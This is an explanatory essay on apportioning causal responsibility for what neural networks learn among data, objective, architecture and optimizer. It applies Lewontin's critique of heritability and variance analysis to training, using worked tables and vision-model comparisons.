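# Apportioning causal responsibility for what a neural network learns among data, objective, architecture and optimizer

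## What are the four factors, and what would it mean to credit one of them?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with an input. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights; no programmer writes them. When researchers explain why a trained network works in a particular way, they often name one cause, such as a pattern in the data or a feature of the architecture that made one solution easy to reach. But training requires data, an objective, an architecture and an optimizer, and if any one of them were missing, there would be no trained network to explain. Apportioning causal responsibility means asking whether each of the four can still have a share of the credit, and how large that share is. Biologists had earlier argued over a similar question about genes and environment, and the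 geneticist Richard Lewontin rejected any such division.

### How training works

Take a language model. It receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. At the start the weights are random and the probabilities are worthless. Training then repeats one short cycle. The procedure draws a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. Calculus supplies the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise it fastest. The procedure moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and draws another batch. The simplest version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), follows the rule

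wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ, dₜ)

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, dₜ for the batch, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

All four factors appear in that line. The batches come from the data. The loss depends on the objective, which defines what counts as an error, and on the architecture, which determines how the weights turn an input into an output. The optimizer is the rule itself and its hyperparameters (settings such as η, chosen before training).

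*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example, a family of language models whose full training record the Allen Institute for AI has published. The data for the first and longest stage of training are Dolma 3 Mix, 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The architecture is a decoder-only transformer, a network in which each token can draw on information from earlier tokens. Three out of every four layers limit this to a window of 4,096 tokens, but the last layer can always draw on all earlier tokens. The objective for such a model is normally cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token. The optimizer's learning rate for the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, rises to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps and then falls to a tenth of that.

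A configuration is one complete choice of all four factors. The same configuration can produce different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the seed fixes both. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes ten GPT-2 models, five small and five medium-sized, that a Stanford team trained on the same corpus, each from its own seed. These are ten networks but only two configurations. If the five small networks work differently from one another, none of the four factors can explain the difference.

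### Where the division comes from

The list comes partly from neuroscience. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain, like an artificial network, optimizes cost functions, and they drew attention to the structured architectures and varied training procedures that machine learning had begun to use. Later neuroscientists named three components that the designer of a network specifies: objective functions, learning rules and architectures. They left out data, plausibly because nobody designs the world an animal grows up in. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, lists training data alongside objective function, architecture and learning rule as the dimensions that modellers vary.

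Machine-learning researchers reached nearly the same list while trying to sort the many techniques that help a network do well on new examples. In *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017) began by asking which elements are "responsible for the value of the learned weights" and found five: the training set, the model family, the error function, the regularization term (a penalty on something other than wrong answers, such as large weights) and the optimization procedure. Counting the error function and the regularization term together as the objective leaves four.

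### Borders that are partly conventional

Sorting actual techniques into the four boxes is harder than the definitions suggest. Data augmentation is a good test. Suppose that, each time a photograph comes up in training, the program first flips or rotates it at random. This looks like a change to the data, and Kukačka and colleagues file it there. But consider the quantity that training now reduces, which is the average over all photographs of

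E[ℓ(τ(x), t)]

where x is a photograph, t its label, τ the random transformation, ℓ the loss on one example and E the average over possible transformations. One can read this as the old objective applied to a larger set of pictures. One can equally read it as a new objective, with the averaging built in, applied to the old pictures. The number is the same, so training cannot tell the readings apart.

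If the random transformation acts on a hidden layer, it starts to look like part of the architecture too. Kukačka and colleagues list dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, under data, architecture and optimization. They concede in an appendix that the line between transforming the data and changing the network is "ambiguous and up to one's taste and goals".

Weight decay shows that the answer can depend on the rest of the configuration. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each step:

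wₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ, dₜ)

Written this way, weight decay belongs to the optimizer. But we can get the same updates by leaving the optimizer unchanged and adding a penalty (λ′/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which is half of λ′ times the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of the penalty is λ′w, so each step subtracts an extra ηλ′w, which equals the λw of the first version when λ′ = λ/η. For plain SGD, then, there is no real difference between assigning weight decay to the optimizer and assigning it to the objective. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that this equivalence fails for adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient according to the size of its past gradients. They also rescale the gradient of a penalty in the loss, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than others. Decay applied outside the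 loss shrinks all weights at the same rate. No value of λ′ makes the two agree at every step, and on image classification, Adam with decay outside the loss (AdamW) gave a test error about 15% lower in relative terms than Adam with the penalty. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that the equivalence also fails for SGD with momentum, a common variant that carries over part of each previous step.

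In next-word prediction, the line between data and objective is unclear. Ordinary text has no labels, but every position in it has a correct answer, the following token, which could be counted as part of either. In a synthetic experiment in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a mask restricts the cross-entropy to five answer tokens in each example, so the source digits, separators and filler tokens add nothing to the loss. Changing or removing the mask would give the network a different objective with the same data, though it would be natural to say afterwards that the network had "learned from" other tokens.

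Initialization doesn't fit neatly into any of the four factors. Random starting weights are drawn from a distribution, such as the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 used in *DepthBench* (2026), a study of how the connections between layers affect the use of depth. Kukačka and colleagues count initialization as part of optimization, but the usual recipes choose the spread of the weights to suit the architecture, and some compute it from the data. Some training runs instead start from a network already trained on different data with a different objective, so the initial weights carry the effects of that earlier configuration.

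These placements matter when someone tries to change one factor and hold the rest fixed. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) compares several language-model architectures at each size under one shared recipe, including the learning rate. *DepthBench* also holds nearly everything fixed in its comparisons, but for its models with 400 million weights the learning rate is tuned separately for each architecture, and one variant needed a search over a higher range than the others. Both policies are defensible. Under a shared learning rate, an architecture can look bad because the rate does not suit it. With separate tuning, part of the apparent effect of the architecture comes from a different optimizer setting. Either comparison can be described as changing only the architecture, depending on what counts as keeping the optimizer fixed.

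### Credit for what?

The thing to explain is a learned mechanism, the internal procedure by which a trained network produces a behaviour, rather than the network's test score. Suppose two networks learn to say which of two whole numbers is larger. One compares the numbers digit by digit from the left, while the other only counts digits and picks the longer number. If every pair in the test differs in length, both score 100%. Someone who studies only the score will conclude that whatever differed between the two training runs had no effect.

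In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make this kind of complaint about research on optimizers. They argue that it has judged optimizers mainly by speed and has given too little attention to the kind of solution each one reaches. They trained a small network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently, and did this separately with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. All three runs began from identical weights, but the network trained with Shampoo ended with a representation that occupied fewer dimensions, and it forgot less of the earlier versions. This is enough reason to keep the optimizer on the list as a source of inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that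 fit the training data equally well). The evidence is modest, though, because the network had a single hidden layer, the researchers tuned the hyperparameters separately for each optimizer, and they call their examples closer to thought experiments. We can also infer little about the procedure a network carries out from the number of dimensions its representation fills.

Even with the mechanism in view, a request to credit a factor can mean three different things.

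1. What produced the mechanism in this model? This concerns one network and its actual history.

2. What explains the differences among models? This concerns a collection of networks, some with the mechanism and some without. A factor that never varies in the collection explains none of the differences in it. If every model is a transformer, architecture in that broad sense drops out of the answer, even if the mechanism could not have arisen in anything else.

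3. What would change it? This concerns what would happen if someone trained again with one or more factors set differently, and the answer depends on which alternatives are on offer.

### Two small tables

Two invented examples show how these questions differ. In both, the data has two settings, D0 and D1, the architecture has two settings, A0 and A1, and the objective and optimizer are fixed. A 1 means the trained network has the mechanism, and a 0 means it doesn't.

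In the both-needed table, the mechanism appears only when D1 is combined with A1. For example, D1 might be text in which names recur after long gaps, and A1 an architecture that can use information from that far back.

| Both-needed | A0 | A1 |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 | 0 | 1 |

In the either-suffices table, the mechanism is absent only when D0 is combined with A0. For example, D1 might be photographs with the objects shifted to many positions in the frame, and A1 might be a network whose layers treat every position alike. Either could lead to recognition that doesn't depend on position.

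| Either-suffices | A0 | A1 |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0 | 1 |
| D1 | 1 | 1 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the outcome when that factor changes, taken over the settings of the others. In the both-needed table, going from D0 to D1 changes the outcome by 0 under A0 and by 1 under A1, so the main effect of the data is ½. In the either-suffices table the same move changes the outcome by 1 under A0 and by 0 under A1, and the main effect is again ½. The architecture also has a main effect of ½ in both tables, by symmetry. Two situations with nearly opposite causal structures therefore have identical main effects. (The average gives A0 and A1 equal weight, which is itself a choice.)

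The interaction distinguishes the two tables. It measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Here it equals the effect of the data under A1 minus their effect under A0, which is 1 − 0 = +1 for the both-needed table and 0 − 1 = −1 for the either-suffices table. An interaction of zero would mean that changing the data had the same effect under both architectures.

In real experiments, the table's entries can be fractions, because networks trained from different random seeds may turn out differently. If three networks out of five develop the mechanism, the entry is 0.6. The table also grows fast as factors are added, and four factors with two settings each already make sixteen configurations. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their first 32-billion-weight reasoning model cost about $2.75 million in computing time, so sixteen runs of that size, with one seed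 each, would cost about $44 million. Experimenters who want to fill every cell therefore have good reason to work with small networks.

The network trained with D1 and A1 has the mechanism in both tables, and inspecting its weights would not reveal which table it belongs to. In the both-needed table, retraining with either D0 or A0 removes the mechanism, while in the either-suffices table one has to replace both. In a collection where every network has architecture A1, the data explain every difference among models in the both-needed case, and there are no differences to explain in the either-suffices case. It is harder to say what produced the mechanism in this one network. If both were needed, neither D1 nor A1 would have produced it without the other. If either would have sufficed, each could have produced it alone, and it is not obvious what it would mean for one of them to have done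 so.

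## Why did Lewontin say that heritability cannot divide up causes?

Genes and environment raise the same difficulty, since no organism develops without both. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, began by separating two tasks. One is to tell alternative causes apart. A doctor may want to know whether a patient is ill because of a single rare gene, or because many common genes of small effect combined badly with the patient's surroundings. Evidence can favour one of these rival explanations over the other. The other task is to say how much each cause contributed when several worked together to produce one result. Lewontin blamed the old question of "nature versus nurture" on a confusion between these tasks, because people treated genes and environment as rivals although every trait comes from both.

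Lewontin compared two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of brick. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to split a man's height into inches that came from his genes and inches that came from his surroundings. He concluded that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. Elliott Sober and Robert Northcott later developed this argument. The network with D1 and A1 in the both-needed table is like the wall built by one man mixing mortar and the other laying bricks.

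### What heritability measures

Geneticists usually avoid this problem by asking about differences among individuals. No one can say how many centimetres of a single plant's height came from its genes, but one can ask how much of the variation in height across a field goes with genetic differences among the plants. Let V_P be the variance of the trait, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and V_G the part of it that goes with differences in genotype (an organism's genetic make-up). Heritability is the ratio

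H² = V_G / V_P

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from differences in genotype. A narrower version, h², counts only the part of the genetic variance, V_G, that comes from adding up the average effects of separate gene variants. Breeders use h² to predict how fast a trait will respond to selection.

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that IQ had a heritability of about 80%, and that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans was therefore too large for environmental differences to explain. In a commentary printed with Lewontin's paper, Steven Rose recalls that Jensen's argument provoked many political and scientific replies.

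Lewontin pointed out that a simple change in the environment can completely alter a trait even if its heritability in some population is 1. For example, some inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated. He was arguing against the belief that a high heritability shows that changing the environment would have little effect.

### The linear model

Estimates of heritability come from the analysis of variance, a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1918. Its starting point is a linear model:

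Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the trait value of one individual, and m is the average over the whole population. G is the average over all individuals with the same genotype as this one, and E is the average over all individuals in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part of the average deviation from m for this combination of genotype and environment that remains after subtracting the separate deviations of G and E. The term e covers everything else, such as measurement errors and accidents of development.

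Two invented tables in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) illustrate the arithmetic. Each table gives the average height of plants for each combination of two genotypes (g1, g2) and three temperatures (e1, e2, e3). All six groups are the same size, and height hardly varies within a group.

| Parallel | e1 | e2 | e3 |
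|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| g2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

| Crossing | e1 | e2 | e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| g2 | 27 | 20 | 13 |

In the crossing table, a g2 plant at e1 is 27 tall, which is 12 above the overall mean of 15. The g2 plants average 20, which accounts for 5 of the 12. Plants at e1 average 16, which accounts for 1, and the interaction is the remaining 6. If we square each of these three parts and average over all six groups, the total variance of 49.7 splits into 25 for genotype, 0.7 for environment and 24 for interaction. The heritability is 25/49.7, or about 0.50. In the parallel table, the variance is 25 for genotype and 16.7 for environment, with no interaction, so the total is 41.7 and the heritability is 0.60.

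Lewontin had two objections to this procedure. The first was that the model is tautological, because every term is in units of the trait. The calculation above used no gene sequences or temperature readings. GE and e are defined as leftovers, so the two sides of the equation must balance however plants grow. To make a claim about causes, we would need a function that gives height from measured temperature and known genotype. Without one, a small environmental term could mean either that the temperature hardly varied or that it varied a great deal and the plants did not respond.

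He also called the analysis local. G and E are averages over one population's genotypes and environments, weighted by how common each is. If those proportions change, the averages and the variance shares change too. A gene that strongly affects a trait contributes nothing to the variance if every member of the population has the same version of it. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports that h² in one yeast population grown under ten conditions ranged from 38% in a rich medium to 76% in cadmium chloride. The paper treats each condition as a separate trait, so this is not quite one heritability that changed with the environment, but a single figure for the population would clearly have been of little use.

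### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction instead of variance shares. A norm of reaction is the table or curve that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The two tables of plant heights are small norms of reaction. Lewontin drew eight schematic graphs to show how badly an analysis of variance can misrepresent norms of reaction. Each graph has an environmental variable such as temperature along the bottom, the trait up the side and a line for each genotype.

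In one graph, the lines for two genotypes both slope upwards with temperature and cross in the middle. The genotypes have the same average over the whole range, so genotype has no main effect but interacts strongly with temperature. If the population lives mostly at the cold end, where the first genotype's line is always higher, an analysis of variance would show strong effects of genotype and environment and hardly any interaction. In a companion graph, the effects of temperature on the two genotypes cancel out across the population. If one genotype becomes much more common, a large environmental component appears, although no plant responds to temperature differently from before.

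His example of enzyme activity is subtler. Activity often rises with temperature to a peak and then falls again, roughly as a parabola, and two genotypes may have parabolas of the same shape with peaks at different temperatures. Some invented numbers show what follows. Let the activity of one genotype at T degrees be 100 − (T − 20)² and that of the other be 100 − (T − 24)², with equal numbers of each genotype at each temperature. The variance shares are then:

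| Temperatures in the population | Genotype | Environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 16, 18 °C | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 °C | 0% | 26% | 74% |

The same two formulas produce both rows. A researcher who studied only the cooler population would report that genotype mattered most and interaction was negligible, while one who studied the wider range would report nearly the reverse.

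Lewontin argued that better sampling would not solve the problem. Even a perfect census of the cooler population would give the first row of the table, because a population is not a random draw from all possible genotypes and environments. The variance components depend not only on the norm of reaction but also on how common each genotype is, which environments the population lives in, and any tendency of some genotypes to end up in particular environments.

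### Why removing a cause can increase the variation

Although the linear model looks like a sum of separate sources, eliminating one source does not necessarily subtract its share of the variance. Lewontin said Jensen had mistakenly assumed that it does, by explaining genetic variance as the variation that would be left if the environment were the same for everyone. Jensen's explanation is correct for the parallel table, where growing all the plants at any one of the three temperatures leaves a variance of 25, exactly V_G. In the crossing table, V_G is also 25, but the remaining variance is 121 at e1, 25 at e2 and 1 at e3. Moving every plant to e1 removes all environmental variation but raises the total variance from 49.7 to 121, because the two genotypes differ most at e1.

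The same thing can happen if we eliminate the genetic differences and keep the genotype that responds more strongly to temperature. Whether the variance rises or falls, and by how much, depends on which setting we keep, and we cannot work that out from the variance components.

Fisher had heard this objection decades earlier. According to Lu and Bourrat, the biologist Lancelot Hogben raised it in a letter to him in the 1930s. Hogben wrote that, when the lines are not parallel, a heritability of x percent does not mean that the variance would fall by x percent if genetic differences were removed. Fisher replied that he thought he saw the point, and that his method "only considers additive effects".

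### How common is additivity?

Lewontin allowed one exception to his argument. If the lines are parallel, genotype and environment have additive effects, so the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. That difference then doesn't depend on the composition of the population, and the analysis of variance can recover it. The exception is therefore useful only if additivity is a reasonable assumption, and Lewontin thought that people arrived at it in four ways, all of them bad.

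Some people assume additivity because it is the simplest hypothesis. Lewontin called this prejudice, and noted that in some dynamic systems the main effects fade as the system nears equilibrium, so that interactions predominate. Others defend additivity as a first approximation, by analogy with the Taylor series, which can approximate a complicated curve with a straight line near a chosen point. Here that point is the mean of one population, so the approximation can't support claims about other populations. Still others run an analysis of variance, find a small interaction and conclude that the effects are additive. The cooler population in the enzyme example shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Finally, some people assume additivity because it suits them. Lewontin gave Jensen's hypothetical graph of IQ against the richness of the environment as an example, and said there was "not a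 scintilla of evidence" for it.

Lewontin illustrated real norms of reaction by graphing measurements that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky had published in 1944. They had taken fourth chromosomes from a wild population of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, bred flies with two copies of the same chromosome, and recorded how well the larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, by very different amounts, and many of the lines on the graph crossed. This is good evidence against assuming additivity, but it doesn't establish how rare additivity is, because it concerns one trait of one species, and few flies outside a laboratory have two identical copies of a whole chromosome. Lewontin also cited experiments on plants with similar results. He admitted that nobody can measure a norm of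 reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many environments.

### What his critics accept and reject

The dispute is about whether we can infer anything about causes from percentages for a population. Nobody has to defend percentages for individuals. Bourrat (2022), in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory*, points out that Fisher had already warned in 1918 against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'", because they blur the distinction between an individual and a population.

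The philosopher Neven Sesardic has been the most persistent defender of the view that heritability estimates do tell us about causes. In *Heritability and Causality* (1993), he argued that critics had "greatly exaggerated" the difficulties. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, examined his case claim by claim and found it uneven. She accepts that a local causal claim is still a causal claim. For example, pressing a key moves the cursor on a screen, even though it would no longer do so if someone rewired the computer. On her reading, Sesardic asks what the key does with the wiring held fixed, while Lewontin is concerned with what happens when the wiring changes.

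She is less persuaded that heritability carries over to similar environments even when additivity fails, since for a trait such as IQ nobody knows which environments count as similar. She also finds no evidence for Sesardic's claim that additivity is common in human behaviour. He cites researchers who had trouble finding interactions, but this is weak evidence if the analysis of variance is insensitive to interactions, as Douglas Wahlsten argued in 1990.

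Lewontin overreached when he ended his paper by calling heritabilities "useless quantities". Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agrees that the estimates depend on the population, but replies that facts about a population are meaningful when people recognize them as such. Sesardic (2015), in *Crossing the ‘explanatory divide’*, observes that even a fairly neutral historian of the debate now treats partitioning variance as a legitimate project, alongside the study of mechanisms. Sesardic also suggests that political bias led Lewontin to his arguments. Even if it did, the variance at e1 in the crossing table would still be 121. Most philosophers of biology still side with Lewontin on causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Heritability*, although it lists several dissenters.

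Lu and Bourrat offer the most exact account of when a causal reading works. They use structural causal models, in which each equation describes how one variable depends on its direct causes and continues to hold when someone intervenes to set those causes. For the parallel table the equation is

P = −10 + 10G + 5E

where P is height, G is 1 or 2 and E is 1, 2 or 3. Suppose we could change every plant's genotype to g1. The variance would fall from 41.7 to 16.7, a drop of 60%. Changing every plant to g2 would give the same drop, and 60% is also the heritability. In this case, then, heritability has a definite causal meaning: it is the proportion of the variance that would disappear if genetic differences did.

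In the crossing table, changing every plant to g1 lowers the variance by 66%, and changing every plant to g2 lowers it by 34%. The average is 50%, which is the heritability, but neither intervention produces a 50% drop. Lu and Bourrat doubt that the average has any practical use and conclude that heritability no longer measures the relative importance of genes in this case. The causal reading also generally fails when genotypes are not distributed independently of environments.

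They reply to Lewontin's other charges that the tautology is a fault only if one wanted to learn about mechanisms, and that it is legitimate to ask what made the actual differences in an actual population. Both replies seem right, but they concede a good deal. Even in the parallel table, the 60% describes only the spread of heights. The average height would be 10 if every plant were changed to g1 and 20 if every plant were changed to g2, and the heritability does not measure that difference.

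Another way to give heritability a causal meaning is to define it without the linear model. *Heritability: a counterfactual perspective* proposes comparing each individual with a hypothetical non-identical twin in exactly the same environment and averaging the size of the difference. Nobody can observe such twins, so data from ordinary populations give only upper and lower bounds on this average. The average still depends on the population, and to that extent Lewontin's objection that heritability is local still applies.

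Lewontin's preferred examples also have problems. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, re-examines a thought experiment from Lewontin's later book *Human Diversity*. Someone plants seeds from one mixed stock in two pots and leaves nitrogen out of one pot's feed. Conditions within a pot are uniform, so the plants in it differ only for genetic reasons, and Lewontin gave the heritability within each pot as 1. Taylor says it is 0, because plants grown from a fresh handful of the same stock would have heights uncorrelated with those of the first plants. We would get 1 only if we treated each seed as a separate variety and cloned it. The heritability therefore depends on what we count as a genotype, even if we agree on what happened in the pots.

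Taylor also objects that Lewontin's graphs, which have temperature on the horizontal axis, make it look easy to identify a measurable factor behind the differences between places. Breeders and fruit-fly geneticists can often identify such a factor because they control the conditions. Researchers who study human behaviour generally cannot, so the norm of reaction is much harder for them to obtain than the graphs suggest.

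### What a small interaction can hide

Some variance analyses find small interactions, at least among genes. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, additive effects accounted for an average of 43% of the variation across yeast traits, and interactions between pairs of genes for 9%. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, show why such results do not imply that the genes mostly act separately.

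Consider a gene with two versions, A and a, so that an organism has zero, one or two copies of A. Geneticists obtain the additive variance by fitting a straight line to the trait against the number of copies. The variance that the line doesn't explain is the dominance variance. Suppose that A is completely dominant, so one copy has the same effect as two. The effects of the copies don't add up, yet if the two versions are equally common, two-thirds of the variance is additive under the standard formulas.

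Huang and Mackay then reversed the order. They first fitted the trait to whether the organism has any copy of A, then fitted additive effects to what remained. This coding attributes two-thirds of the variance to dominance even for a gene whose copies do add up. They tried similar alternatives on data about human height, fitting dominance first in one case and interactions between randomly paired points in the genome first in another. Both the dominance component and the interaction component came out larger than the usual additive component.

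The both-needed table has the same property. With equal weight on its four cells, the total variance is 3/16, and the main effect of the data, the main effect of the architecture and their interaction each contribute 1/16. The two separate main effects therefore account for two-thirds of the variance, although neither D1 nor A1 has any effect without the other.

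## Does Lewontin's argument hold for neural networks?

We can apply Lewontin's argument to training once we match up the terms. A trained network corresponds to the organism, and the trait is some outcome of training, such as whether the network has a particular mechanism. Architecture resembles genotype because it exists before training begins, and data resemble the environment, though the arithmetic would be the same if we swapped the two labels. The population is a collection of trained networks, and the seed corresponds to the accidents of development. The norm of reaction is the table of outcomes for every configuration. With four factors instead of two, the variance splits into four main effects and eleven interactions, or fifteen parts instead of three, but two factors are enough to test the argument.

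### Variance shares for the two small tables

The equal thirds in the both-needed table depend on all four configurations being equally common. Let p be the fraction of networks trained on D1 and q the fraction with architecture A1, and suppose that the choice of data is independent of the choice of architecture. The variance then has three parts:

- data: q²p(1 − p)
- architecture: p²q(1 − q)
- interaction: p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

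If 90% of the networks have A1 and half have D1, the data's part becomes 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025, and the other two parts are 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 each. The data now account for 82% of the variance.

The same formulas apply to the either-suffices table, with p replaced by 1 − p and q by 1 − q, because in that table the mechanism is absent only when D0 is combined with A0.

| Example | Networks with D1 | Networks with A1 | Data | Architecture | Interaction |
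|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Both-needed | 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Both-needed | 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Either-suffices | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Either-suffices | 50% | 90% | 5% | 47% | 47% |

Networks learn the same way in all three rows where both factors are needed. Only the mix of configurations changes, and most of the credit moves from data to architecture. When both factors are needed, the one whose necessary setting occurs in fewer networks has the larger main effect.

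Under equal weights, the two examples have identical main effects and identical shares. At the 90% mix their shares differ, but someone who didn't already know the table couldn't interpret 82% or 5%.

Lewontin's point about removing a cause also holds. In the both-needed table with an equal mix, the total variance is 0.1875, and the architecture's share is one third. That share doesn't predict how the variance changes when every network has the same architecture. If we give every network A1, the variance rises to 0.25, because the outcome now depends entirely on the data and half the networks have D1. If we give every network A0, the variance falls to zero.

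### What experimenters can do with networks

Unlike researchers who study human traits, experimenters can train the same architecture on any dataset they have, as many times as their compute allows. They can assign datasets to architectures at random or train every combination of the two. Taylor's complaint that researchers often cannot identify the environmental factor behind a difference also mostly does not apply, because the experimenter chose the dataset and can inspect it.

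The effects of random seeds are also easier to measure than those of accidents of development. Suppose the mechanism appears in only 60% of runs with D1 and A1, and never in the other three cells. If the four cells are equally common, the total variance is 0.1275. Differences between seeds account for 0.06 of this, or 47%, and data, architecture and their interaction account for about 18% each. An experimenter can measure the variation between seeds by training several networks in each cell, whereas a biologist would need clones. With only one network per cell, the variation between seeds can't be separated from the interaction.

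There are limits. Nobody can list all possible datasets, so a measured norm of reaction covers only the settings that someone thought to try.

The other difference from biology makes variance shares less useful. A field of plants contains each genotype in some actual proportion, which is why Freese could reply to Lewontin that facts about a population are worth knowing. A set of training runs has no such proportions until an experimenter chooses them. If someone trains nine A1 networks for every A0 network, the 82% reflects that choice as much as it reflects learning. Functional analysis of variance, a method for ranking hyperparameters, also requires a chosen distribution. If the proportions came from published models or models in use, the shares would describe a real population, but those proportions reflect cost and fashion.

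Researchers who study human traits can at least say that variance shares are the best they can get. Someone who has trained networks in all four cells already has the norm of reaction and can report its four numbers instead.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Lewontin's graphs of crossing lines have a well-known counterpart in computer vision. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels, and its responses shift when an object shifts. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them like tokens of text. Any patch can use information from any other, and the network must learn nearly everything about the patches' spatial arrangement from the data.

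*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared vision transformers with convolutional networks as the training dataset grew. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, vision transformers trained without strong regularization scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size from the ResNet family. The order reversed when the networks were pre-trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 303 million images, and then trained more briefly on ImageNet. A large vision transformer classified 87.76% of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 87.54% for a large ResNet pre-trained on the same data, and an even larger vision transformer reached 88.55%. The paper summarized the result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

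If the lines cross, which architecture is better depends on the dataset, and the average effect of architecture depends on which dataset sizes are averaged. The same experiments showed another interaction, this time within one architecture family. The Large vision transformer did worse than the smaller Base version after pre-training on ImageNet and about equally well after pre-training on 14 million images, and the larger models showed their full benefit only with JFT-300M. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the networks came to work differently inside.

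Later comparisons suggest that part of the original crossing came from the choice of convolutional network. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that many papers had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet. Stronger convolutional networks were available early on. *CoAtNet* (2021) lists 89.2% for NFNet-F4+, a purely convolutional network pre-trained on JFT-300M, above the 88.55% of the best vision transformer of 2020 on the same data. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that its redesigned convolutional networks matched or outperformed Swin Transformers of similar size after large-scale pre-training.

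Smith and colleagues then pre-trained NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images and reached 90.4% on ImageNet. Pre-training their largest network took roughly 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Vision transformers had reached between 90.2% and 90.45%, using an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core hours on the same hardware. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers had learned from a 3-billion-image version of the dataset and the NFNets were optimized for those chips. Even so, the two architectures seem to perform about equally well at the largest scale. Architecture and dataset size still interact if vision transformers start behind on small datasets and catch up with NFNets on large ones without overtaking them.

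The table's "convolutional" setting was too coarse because it covered both the original ResNet and NFNet, which have different norms of reaction. A biologist who grouped several genotypes under one name would have the same problem.

### When factors come in pairs

These studies also used different optimizers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained all their own networks with Adam, including the ResNets, which were usually trained with SGD. They had found that Adam worked slightly better for ResNets in their setting. Smith and colleagues pre-trained their NFNets using SGD with momentum. Practitioners often pair an architecture with the optimizer, regularization and amount of data they expect to suit it, so these factors are correlated across published models.

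Geneticists call the corresponding problem gene-environment covariance. If the effects of genes and environment simply add up, the variance of the trait is

V_P = V_G + V_E + 2Cov(G, E)

where V_E is the variance due to the environment and the last term is positive when favourable genotypes tend to occur in favourable environments. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, discuss who should get credit for it. One of their cases is an old thought experiment in which a country refuses to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would then lower reading scores, and conventional methods would attribute the whole effect to genes. Lynch and Bourrat defend a similar answer. They argue that the covariance belongs in heritability when it originates in the children's own genotypes, as it does here, but not when it comes from an environment that the children's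 parents passed on to them.

Engineers can create the same pattern. If they give vision transformers more images because they believe transformers need them, the benefit of the extra images would count towards architecture under this rule. That would reasonably describe how the models came about, but it would be a poor guide to what happens when a convolutional network gets the extra images. In machine learning, a team can test that, as Smith and colleagues did.

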